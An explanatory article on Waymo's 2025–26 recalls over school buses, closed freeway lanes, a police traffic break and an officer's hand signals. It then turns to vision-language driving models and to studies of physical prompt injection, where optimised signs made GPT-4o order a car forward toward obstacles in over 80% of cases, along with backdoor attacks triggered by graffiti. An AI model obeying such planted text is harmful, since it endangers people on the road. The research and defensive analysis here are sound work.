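The prediction was also at fault, not just the ranking. A school bus with its stop arm out is staying put, so a car waiting for it is seldom in its way. The ranking gave the mistaken prediction priority, and the right ranking would have made it harmless. The case also shows brittleness, since the ranking had caused no known trouble until engineers changed a different part of the software.

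The incident that led to the federal investigation may have had another cause. According to NHTSA's letter, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it, past the extended stop arm. The letter does not describe the car stopping and then restarting. The software might have classified the bus's signals as not applying to a car joining from the side, a failure of applicability. The regulator asked Waymo for video, the car's planned paths, its forecasts for other road users and an explanation of each decision, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

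Counts from the schools also suggest that the recall report doesn't cover everything. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The combined 25 violations are about twice the number of citations that Waymo tied to the fault. The difference could come from uncited violations, different dates or other faults. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had reported a fix.

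On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, a formal check on whether an earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It wrote that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the regulator has not published the total number of incidents.

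Without the total, the claim that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence about how well it worked. The first known incident came only eight weeks before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even excluding school holidays, more than half of all incidents could have come after the fix if the weekly rate had dropped by three-quarters. The fleet was also growing. But a fix that removed the fault should have left almost no incidents of this kind, so either the fault survived in some form or the cars were passing buses for other reasons. At least one later case had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer in January 2026.

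### Cones across freeway lanes

The second recall concerns roadworks and covers 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo first submitted in June and amended on 2 July, lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in 38 days.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes under construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that one was carrying a couple, who said it sped through the zone with police following. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the cars on 16 June and started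 to return them to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a failure of precedence, in which the software knew about the closure but treated something else as more urgent, and the second is a missed cue. Waymo's wording does not specify which happened, or how often.

The report's chronology narrows down the cause in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that the six cars there "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, so precedence wasn't a factor. For the seven Bay Area cars, the report repeats both explanations. The remedy doesn't settle the cause, because it improves recognition of construction zones, raises their priority over other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it might be in one. Waymo could have made all three changes because it was unsure of the cause or because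 it had found several.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, objects less to the faults than to their sequence, in which six events in April were followed by mitigations and then by seven events in May. He counts the recall as the third in which a quick fix had failed. Another recall that spring, over cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes, had also begun with an interim remedy.

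The third recall, 26E086, gives his complaint more weight. Waymo filed it on 19 November 2026 for its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 events.

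Waymo cars entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days before the June remedy and 11 times in 40 days some months after it, so the remedy did not stop the entries. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen further than the count, because the fleet was larger in the autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The autumn entries were therefore probably spread over more freeway miles. Determining whether the remedy reduced the rate would require the freeway mileage for both periods, and the counts are small enough that chance could explain a modest difference.

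The failed judgement is harder to identify this time. Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, attributing it to California's motor vehicle regulator but linking to the recall filing. The phrase again combines two faults. Recognising a closure wrongly is an error of perception or of applicability, such as assigning the cones to the next lane. Failing to avoid a closure that the software has recognised is an error of planning and possibly of precedence.

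According to Waymo's summary in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car may enter "and continue driving in" a closed lane. Crews usually mark the start of a closure with a slanting row of cones, and a car that has slipped through may see an open, empty lane ahead even though the lane is still closed. Unless the car remembered the cones, it would have no reason to leave. Relying only on the current view would explain why cars kept going after they had entered, but none of the published descriptions establishes whether this happened.

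Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because if 24% of such entries ended in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. A car in a closed lane can meet workers on foot and parked machinery, and the main protection left is its ability to detect and avoid them.

### The rolling roadblock and the California ban

The day after the three November entries, a Waymo car met a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, Hogan explains, one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic, for example so that someone can clear debris from the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake. It went briefly on to the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to Rivers.

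In a traffic break, an officer instructs drivers by how the patrol car moves. There is no sign, and the officer need not gesture. The instruction overrides both the posted speed limit and the ordinary permission to overtake a slower vehicle. Hogan, who had not heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, writes that his first one confused him and that he slowed down and stayed behind. A driver can respond correctly without knowing the rule by treating a police car with flashing lights as a reason not to pass.

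The public accounts don't describe how the software classified the patrol car. It may have missed the cue by detecting only a slow vehicle changing lanes, or it may have recognised a police car at work and passed anyway, failing to give the cue precedence over the ordinary rules. The June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A rolling roadblock can happen on any stretch of freeway, so the improvement may not have been active.

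California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing the traffic break and three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A department spokesman cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country the following week. At the time of the recall, it had no software fix for closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The company called the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex settings.

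Waymo had narrowed what SAE International's standard calls its operational design domain. This reliably avoids a type of road but is costly for a robotaxi service. It doesn't improve how the software handles cones, which crews also put out on city streets.

### The officer behind the traffic

The fourth recall, 26E087, is the clearest case of a car failing to retain a cue it could no longer see. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

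The car detected the officer, understood his signal, gave it precedence and obeyed, and went wrong only when it could no longer see him. Waymo gave Reuters a consistent summary, in which the car followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. It remains unclear whether the software discarded the instruction, which would call for a longer memory, or remembered it but judged that it had expired, which would call for a better rule for when a stop ends.

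The car also drove into a space it could not fully see. More caution around blocked views might have prevented the collision even after the software lost track of the officer, so the crash probably had two causes.

A stop sign is easier for a car to remember than an officer's signal to stop. Most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested cleared a stored sign once they had passed its location. An officer's signal instead ends when the officer waves the car on, returns control to the traffic lights or leaves, and a car whose view is blocked can miss all three.

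A simple model gives an idea of the odds. Suppose that an officer holds each stream of traffic for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. The chance that a stop is still in force t seconds after the car last saw the officer is then

P(still in force) = e^(−t/30)

The chance that the instruction still applies is about 90% after 3 seconds, 72% after 10 seconds and 37% after 30 seconds. A car that drops the instruction as soon as the officer disappears in effect treats that chance as 0%. Real officers don't behave this randomly, but over a few seconds almost any reasonable assumption favours waiting.

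The model does not use all the evidence in the scene. The vehicles that hid the officer were cross-traffic, which normally moves because the officer has let it go while holding the other stream. Their movement was therefore a sign that the stop was still in force. Human drivers make this inference without effort, but software can make it only if it treats the movements of other cars as evidence about instructions it cannot detect.

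Waiting indefinitely would also be wrong, because the car would block the junction if the officer had left. A workable rule might keep the car stopped for some seconds after the officer disappears from view, extend the stop for as long as cross-traffic keeps moving, and then have the car edge forward for a better view or ask a remote worker. A longer wait reduces the risk of moving too soon but increases the risk of blocking the junction. Waymo has updated how its cars respond to hand signals, but the public descriptions do not include the new rule.

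Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, after discussions with the regulator about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies. The school bus fix had been completed eight weeks after the first known event.

### Broken rules and crash rates

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to crash much less often than human drivers. The company estimated that through the end of 2025 its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same cities, 83% fewer crashes that set off airbags and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* gives the company's figure as 92% fewer in June 2026, and Rivers gives 95% by the autumn.

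These are Waymo's own calculations, and they depend on how it estimates the human rate. Outside checks exist, but none is fully independent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a light. In another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The article judged this pattern consistent with Waymo's claims, but it relied on Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes and did not recalculate the rates.

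In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. A company has less influence over insurance claims than over its own crash reports, although Waymo staff took part in this study too.

The low crash rate is consistent with the recalls because it doesn't count events that end without a collision. By Waymo's account, none of the school-bus events it linked to its December recall ended in a collision, and neither did any of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes. Such events are also rare relative to the distance driven, which Understanding AI put at more than 100 million miles for the seven months it reviewed. A fault that endangers road workers or children a few dozen times a year could continue for a long time before it changed an average made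 up mostly of ordinary city driving. The figures through 2025 also contain little evidence about freeways, since Waymo was still testing freeway driving that October and had not extended it to the whole fleet.

The crash record and the recalls point to opposite kinds of error. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars contributed to a serious crash, they had almost always been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it. More than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. In the recalls, cars moved when they should have waited or entered places they should have avoided. If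 a developer responded to the recalls by making cars stop whenever a cue was in doubt, there would probably be more crashes like the one on US 101.

Human drivers are also bad at some of the same tasks. In a 2019 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 131,000 school-bus drivers in 39 states counted roughly 95,000 vehicles passing their buses illegally on a single day, or nearly three for every four buses. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before deciding on the December recall, but the report to NHTSA gives no rate.

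The survey and the citations can't be compared directly. Bus drivers counted every pass they saw, while citations cover only passes that somebody documented and pursued. Neither figure includes the vehicles that stopped and waited. In its December 2025 letter, the regulator asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters would give Waymo's failure rate, but a fair comparison would also need the number of encounters for human drivers.

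## Models that read signs and reason about them

Waymo changed its software for school buses, cones and hand signals only after its cars had mishandled them on the road. Such fixes cover the situations that prompted them and others much like them. A car may next encounter a board propped against a gate with the handwritten words "Bridge out, go round by the church". A human driver understands such a board at once, even without having seen one before. A conventional sign detector assigns each sign it finds to one of a fixed list of types, and none of them fits this board.

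In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged sign collections from around the world into a set of more than a million images in 454 categories. The categories are all types of official sign, so a newly painted sentence fits none of them. In their survey of road perception, Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from closed lists of categories to software that interprets the rules expressed by signs, lights and markings.

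Vision-language models are the main candidates for that job. They are trained on a vast range of images and text, much of it unrelated to driving, so they may already be able to interpret a flood notice or a hand-drawn arrow. The argument for using them is that unusual situations are too varied for engineers to list and too rare to collect in bulk, but a model with broad general knowledge might handle one the first time it comes up.

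### From camera image to driving decision

A vision-language model turns pictures and words into the same kind of numbers. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of attacks on vehicles that use such models, write the calculation as

y = f_l( f_v(I₁, …, I_N), f_t(p) )

Here I₁ to I_N are the camera images and p is the prompt, the developer's written instructions to the model. The vision encoder f_v converts the images into lists of numbers, and f_t does the same for the prompt. The language model f_l combines the two and generates the output y piece by piece, much as a chatbot does.

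Designs differ mainly in their output. DriveLM, a research system, asks the model a chain of questions about six camera views, three facing forward and three facing back. The questions cover what is in the scene, what it will do next and what the car should do, and the output is an action such as "brake" or "turn left". EMMA, a research model from Waymo, produces a path instead. According to Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, it takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and returns a series of waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next.

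In either design, an instruction in the scene can influence the output just as any other part of the picture can. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that nothing in the image data marks whether the words came from a road authority, an advertiser or a passer-by. In a modular system, by contrast, a misread sign first has to pass through a sign module with a fixed set of outputs, which does not include instructions such as "go round by the church". That limit makes the older system useless at the farm gate, but it also blocks many false instructions.

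### What runs in cars today

Waymo's robotaxis use a vision-language model, which the company trained using Google's Gemini, alongside a fast sensor system. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so the geometry of the scene gives no reason to avoid them, but the vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, includes a diagram that lists written rationales among the model's outputs.

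Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints". According to the post, vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. The large models Waymo trains first do not fit in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. Impressive results from a demonstration with a full-sized Gemini therefore may not carry over to the model in the car.

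Some competitors give the learned model more control. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and the companies say these networks can reason like humans. Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates, but it released no test results with that claim. Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of reasoning models for driving, is planned to run at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe for the ride-hailing company Bolt (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). The project is due to start with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

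All these developers have to make a large model answer quickly on a small computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses this problem. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so each extra second of computation adds 13 metres to its stopping distance. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes a test without any such engineering, in which three researchers had general-purpose language models drive a rented Toyota Corolla through a course of cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches.

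### Evidence from rare scenes

Much of the public evidence that these models cope with rare scenes comes from demonstrations. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher showed an unusual road scene that Gemini had described correctly, including a distant petrol station, and concluded that such models generalise well to rare events. On one of Vanhoucke's slides, a model is asked whether a car may park in a particular spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday, and answers that it may, for up to an hour. However, presenters choose their examples, and a system that describes a scene correctly must still complete several more steps to manoeuvre correctly.

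Zhao, Qi and colleagues ran a more systematic test, comparing ordinary image classifiers, models that had first learned from unlabelled images, and vision-language models. They also trained separate versions that had seen no signs from the region under test. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, performed strongly on signs from unseen regions and on rare categories, which supports the claim that broad training helps with unfamiliar signs. But the test images are cropped around the sign, which removes the surroundings that would show whether it applies, and every sign in the set has an official category. EMMA's competitive results on two public benchmarks provide little evidence on either point, since those benchmarks consist largely of ordinary recorded driving.

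A model can read an unexpected notice and still leave it out of its plan. Chang and colleagues tested seven models, most of which could identify text written on an image more than 80% of the time. They then gave each model an image-editing task and added a notice to the picture, such as a warning not to change it. GPT-4o produced a plan that followed the notice in 65% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9% and GPT-5 in 4%. In a street scene edited to include a "Road Closed" sign, an unprotected model told to drive forward did so.

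Waymo's record is mixed evidence at best. Its August 2026 post uses a police officer's hand signals at a crash scene to show where the driving model helps. But the collision at the officer-controlled junction had happened three months earlier, and Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes that autumn. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the date when the driving model entered service or how often its hints change a car's path. The incidents therefore do not test the model, but they do show that failures of this kind persisted in a fleet that Waymo describes as having such a model in its design.

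### The CHAI study

If written words can change a car's plan, an attacker can write words to change it. Burbano and colleagues call this command hijacking. They assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or its software and can only put a readable sign in view of its cameras. This differs from projecting a standard sign, or leaving one in the wrong place, because the sign can carry any wording that a language model would interpret as an instruction.

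The researchers attacked a version of DriveLM that used one of two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller, openly available InternVL. From a public driving dataset, they chose street images where a wrong command could lead to a collision, such as people on a crossing in front of a stationary car. Because the models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran every unaltered image 11 times and treated the most common answer as normal. They then used an automated method to search for sign wording and colours that would change the answer across several images at once, and tested the resulting signs on images not used in the search.

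With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen command in 81.8% of cases on the images used in the search and 81.9% on new images. The team then tested printed signs with a small robotic car. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was to stop, and the attack counted as a success if the model issued a command to proceed.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
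| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveLM, new street images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often gave the wrong command even with no sign present, which accounts for much of its error rate under attack. The attack raised the error rate on new street images by 18 percentage points for InternVL and 80 points for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's larger increase to its better text recognition.

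The explanations that GPT-4o generated on the small vehicle mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to believe that moving forward was safe. The model had detected the hazard but gave the sign's text too much weight relative to the rest of the image. In another test, a genuine stop sign was in view, and adding the planted sign changed the recommended action from stopping to turning left.

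Plain signs often failed. In a scene with people crossing the road, a plain sign telling the car to go ahead did not change GPT-4o's decision to stop, but the same word in other colours reversed it. On average, appearance mattered less for driving than this example suggests. Signs telling the car to proceed worked 66% of the time with phrases from the team's search in plain lettering, and 84% when the colours were optimised too. The improvement was larger in a separate task in which a drone had to choose a rooftop to land on, where the rate rose from 26% to 73%. For driving, a crude sign with well-chosen words was already a serious threat.

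Burbano and colleagues did not test their attack on a commercial robotaxi, and their results don't transfer directly to one. They used off-the-shelf models with no special training for driving and collected little more than a hundred images across all their tasks. Their attacker knew the instructions in the model's prompt and could try out signs on the model beforehand. Most importantly, the language model chose the action, and the test included no equivalent of Waymo's fast sensor system or its separate check on trajectories. The success rates therefore measure how often the model gave the wrong command, not how often a complete vehicle would carry it out.

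Other work suggests that the weakness extends beyond this test. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance, lighting and motion blur, using a method that did not require trying out signs on the target system. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studied wearable cameras, found that models with stronger reasoning were not necessarily harder to fool. Planted text worked best when it suited the scene and when the user wanted a decision or directions from the model, which is roughly what a car would use it for.

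### Openness to false instructions

These results fit a more general argument about any car that follows instructions its developers did not foresee:

1. Some valid instructions on the road take a form that no developer has listed.
2. A car can follow them only if words or gestures in the scene can change its plan without matching a stored list.
3. People with no authority over the road can produce words and gestures of the same form.
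4. The car has no evidence that separates the valid ones from the others.

It follows that a car which obeys the valid instructions will obey the false ones just as often. The argument can also be put as a matter of degree. If a is the share of valid instructions that the car follows and b is the share of false ones, then

a − b ≤ d

where d measures how different the two kinds look to the car, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Suppose that d is 0.3. A car that follows 95% of valid notices must then follow at least 65% of false ones, however good its reasoning. A better model can use the available evidence more fully, but it cannot push the gap above d. Only more evidence can do that.

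A developer can avoid the second premise by not having the car follow unforeseen instructions, but the car will then drive past the board at the farm gate or stop in front of it. The third premise is hard to deny, since anyone can paint a sign. The fourth is the weak one, because a car normally has some evidence beyond the words on the sign. A detour notice next to cones, a works van and a line of turning traffic is more credible than the same notice taped to a lamp post on an open road.

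Chang and colleagues tested something close to this argument, using helpful notices that a model should follow and misleading ones that it should ignore. In their terms, a model fails closed when it misses a helpful notice and fails open when it follows a misleading one. They first added a step that listed all the text in the image before the model made its plan. With this step, Gemini followed 52% of helpful notices, up from 45%, but also 36% of misleading ones, up from 6%. Claude followed 28% of helpful notices, up from 9%, and 29% of misleading ones, up from 12%. Attending more closely to text made both models more likely to follow either kind of notice, as the argument predicts. GPT-4o was an exception, following more helpful notices and fewer misleading ones.

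The researchers then added a step in which the model judged whether each piece of text was a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the task. With this step, all seven models followed 3.3% or less of the misleading notices, and six of them followed between 90% and 100% of the helpful ones. At least in this test, a separate judgement can therefore help a model resist misleading notices without making it ignore helpful ones.

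The test was easier than real driving because the helpful notices were all prohibitions, such as a copyright warning, while the misleading ones asked for something new, such as a different edit. A judge could sort them by type without working out who had written them, and would presumably have accepted a forged prohibition as helpful. A fake "Road Closed" sign poses the same problem because it has the form and content of a real one. The method was tested on only two driving scenes, both edited, one with a closed road and one with a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT", and it got both right. Chang and colleagues also warn that a model might trust text with an official tone more than a polite request.

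### What a defence would have to do

The simplest defence against planted text is to remove all written instructions before the model plans. When Chang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the model followed none of the notices, misleading or helpful. A car with such a filter would be safe from planted text but no better than the older detectors at reading a handwritten detour.

Checking the source would address the fourth premise directly. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works only where there is a fixed set of trusted people, as with a smart speaker that obeys the members of one household. A street has no such set, and a flagger at a burst water main may be a contractor not listed in any system. A cardboard notice also carries no proof of who wrote it, unlike a radio message with a digital signature. That leaves circumstantial evidence such as uniforms, vehicles and equipment,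 which makes deception harder but does not rule it out, since anyone can buy a high-visibility jacket.

Another approach accepts that the car will sometimes be wrong about the source and limits what an unverified instruction can make it do. Let p be the chance that the instruction is genuine, W the harm of following a false one and V the harm of ignoring a valid one. Following it is the better choice when

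p > W / (W + V)

If ignoring a valid notice to stop is 50 times as harmful as obeying a false one, the car should stop whenever p, the probability that the notice is valid, is above 2%. For a notice telling the car to drive past a barrier, the harms might be reversed, and p would have to exceed 98%. These ratios are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real, and it suggests a rule that unverified words may make a car more cautious but never less. Under this rule, most of the dangerous commands in the CHAI study would have had no effect.

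The rule would let anyone with a marker pen stop a robotaxi, and a car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash, as the one on US 101 did. It would also reject valid permissions, including a worker's sign that directs traffic through on the wrong side of the cones. A car could pass those cases to a remote worker, who would have somewhat more common sense but would see the same doubtful sign through a camera and have no more proof that it was genuine.

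Independent collision avoidance works without judging the sign. Waymo describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. If it works as described, it would block a path towards people on a crossing even if a sign had led the driving model to propose it. The same protection extends to attacks that involve no planted sign, which checks on road signs would miss. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that a short phrase inserted into a driving model's prompt, as a compromised app might do, could override both the images and the model's reasoning. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with a model's training so that graffiti later triggers the wrong behaviour.

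But a collision check can reject only paths that are physically dangerous or illegal, so it would not stop a false detour down an empty, open street. The same limit applies to Waymo's burning vehicle, where the driving model is useful because it flags a path that the geometry allows. A false hint in such a scene would send the car on a needless but drivable diversion, which the check would not reject. Enforcing traffic laws raises another problem, because an officer may wave a car through a red light. Waymo's post does not explain how the system treats that case. A check that never allows the car through would overrule the officer, while one that makes an exception has to establish that the person waving is an officer.

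## High-definition maps

A driving model that sees an unfamiliar sign has little besides the camera image to judge whether the sign is genuine. A high-definition map adds a second source of evidence, an earlier record of the road. This can give the car reason to doubt a stop sign pictured on a billboard, but also a genuine sign that a crew put up that morning.

### What the map stores

An ordinary navigation map represents a street as a named line, while a high-definition map represents each lane separately, with measured edges. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes the maps that companies had released to researchers. One of the most detailed, from Waymo, contains lane boundaries and their type of marking, the speed limit of each lane, crosswalks, speed bumps, and the position of every stop sign and the lanes it governs.

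The link between a sign and its lanes helps most in deciding whether the sign applies to the car. Without a map, software has to infer the link from geometry, which Lazar and colleagues' tests showed to be unreliable. With a map, the software finds the car's lane and looks up the signs attached to it. A stop sign for a parallel road is attached to other lanes, so the car can ignore it even if the camera detects it clearly. Lambert and Hays also describe how a planner can treat the mapped lanes as legal "rails" and plan beyond the range of the sensors.

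Before Waymo opens in a new region, its staff drive the streets manually to record them for its map, according to AI Magazine (2025). Software can do part of this work. In an on-road trial described in their paper on sign recognition, Zhao and colleagues combined a recognised sign, a generated text of its rule and its estimated position into a map entry. If such a process attaches a sign to the wrong lane, every car that uses the map receives the same error.

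### Finding the car in the map

The lookup fails if the car is wrong about which lane it is in. Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, and a lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so the car needs a better estimate. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, a system from the logistics arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, obtain one in four steps:

1. The satellite position selects the right piece of the map.
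2. The cameras detect lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks.
3. The software pairs each detected element with one in the map and sets aside any mapped element that appears to be out of date.
4. The software calculates the position and heading at which the pairs line up best.

The last step amounts to choosing the pose T, meaning the car's position and heading, that minimises

Σ |T·mᵢ − pᵢ|² / σᵢ²

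Here mᵢ is a point that the cameras detected, pᵢ is the matching point in the map and σᵢ is the combined uncertainty of the two. Points with large uncertainty have little influence on the result.

On 100 recorded city scenes, the average error was 12 cm sideways and 59 cm along the road. In a tenth of cases, the error along the road was more than 1.43 m. Lane lines run in the direction of travel, so they fix a car's sideways position well, but a car a metre further forward detects almost the same lines. Only features that cross the road, such as crosswalks, fix its position along the road. Lane-level lookup is therefore fairly safe with this method, but a car that relied on it alone to stop at a line could end up on the crosswalk. Du and colleagues used only cameras and plan to add lidar.

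An out-of-date map also makes the car's estimate of its position less accurate. On a second set of recordings, which included real changes to the road, the average sideways error was 16 cm when the software matched against every mapped element and 13 cm when it first excluded those that seemed outdated.

### Doubting a sign that is not in the map

The invented fleet described earlier detected 10,000 stop-sign shapes. The cars had to obey 9,950 of them, and the other 50 were on billboards, lorries or other roads. If the map contains 9,930 of the genuine signs and lacks 20 that are new, temporary or held by a road worker, then 70 of the detected shapes have no map entry, and 20 of those are genuine.

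| What the car does | False stops | Missed signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys every shape | 50 | 0 |
| Applies a context filter to every shape | 5 | 50 |
| Ignores every shape that is not in the map | 0 | 20 |
| Applies the filter only to shapes that are not in the map | 5 | 0.1 |

The filter from the earlier example rejects 90% of the shapes that don't apply and 0.5% of the genuine signs. Most of the genuine signs it rejected were permanent ones that the map could have confirmed. Once permanent signs on the map bypass the filter, it can wrongly reject signs only among the remaining 20.

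A car that ignored every unmapped sign would be right in 50 cases out of 70. The 20 signs it missed would be the temporary ones, which people put up because something about the road has become dangerous. This is the reverse of the billboard error. Lambert and Hays warn that a car that treats its map as a hard constraint can make "confident but incorrect assumptions".

The last row is probably too favourable, because it assumes that the filter works as well on a paddle in a worker's hand as on a sign on a post. If the filter wrongly rejected a fifth of the temporary signs, the cars would miss four. The table also leaves out signs that a crew has removed but that are still in the map, which might make a car stop at an empty corner.

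Waymo (2020) said that its cars compare live sensor data with the map. A car that detects a change in the road can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. The entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 show that this comparison, if it still works as described, does not always keep a car off a road that has changed.

### How out of date a map becomes

Suppose that changes arise on each kilometre of road at a steady rate of r per day, and that the operator corrects the map every T days. Just after a correction, no changes are outstanding. The number then grows to rT just before the next one, so the average over the whole cycle is half of that:

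average outstanding changes per km = rT / 2

A trip of L kilometres meets, on average, L times as many stale spots as a single kilometre does. If r is 0.01, an invented rate equal to one change per kilometre every 100 days, a 10 km trip with daily corrections meets an average of 0.01 × 1 / 2 × 10 = 0.05 stale spots, so about one trip in 20 meets one. Hourly corrections reduce this to one twenty-fourth, or about one trip in 480.

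The formula assumes that each round of updates catches every change and reaches the cars at once. If a round catches any given change with probability d, and a correction takes a further D days to reach the cars, the average becomes

r × [T × (1/d − 1/2) + D]

A change waits half a round on average for its first inspection, and then a further 1/d − 1 rounds until one of them catches it. For the same road and the same 10 km trip, the results are:

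| Invented case | Stale spots per trip | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily rounds, every change caught, no delay | 0.05 | 1 trip in 20 |
| Hourly rounds, every change caught, no delay | 0.002 | 1 trip in 480 |
| Hourly rounds, half of changes caught each time | 0.006 | 1 trip in 160 |
| Hourly rounds, every change caught, one day to process | 0.10 | 1 trip in 10 |

Hourly survey rounds followed by a day of processing keep a map less current than daily rounds with no processing delay. Processing may well be the bottleneck. Lin, Chin and colleagues (2025) write in *SceneEdited* that research on detecting changes has advanced significantly but that a clear gap remains between detecting a change and correcting a three-dimensional map. They built a test of map correction by adding objects to a stored city map and removing others, so that software has to find the differences in street photographs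 and repair the map.

Lambert and Hays measured how often roads change, using five months of data from a driverless fleet in six US cities. They divided the maps into 30-by-30-metre squares and counted changes to lane layout and crosswalks. Over the five months, 0.68% of squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.07% in Palo Alto. A kilometre of road crosses about 33 squares, so r is about 0.0015 per km per day in Pittsburgh and 0.00016 in Palo Alto. The invented value of 0.01 is between six and seven times the Pittsburgh value.

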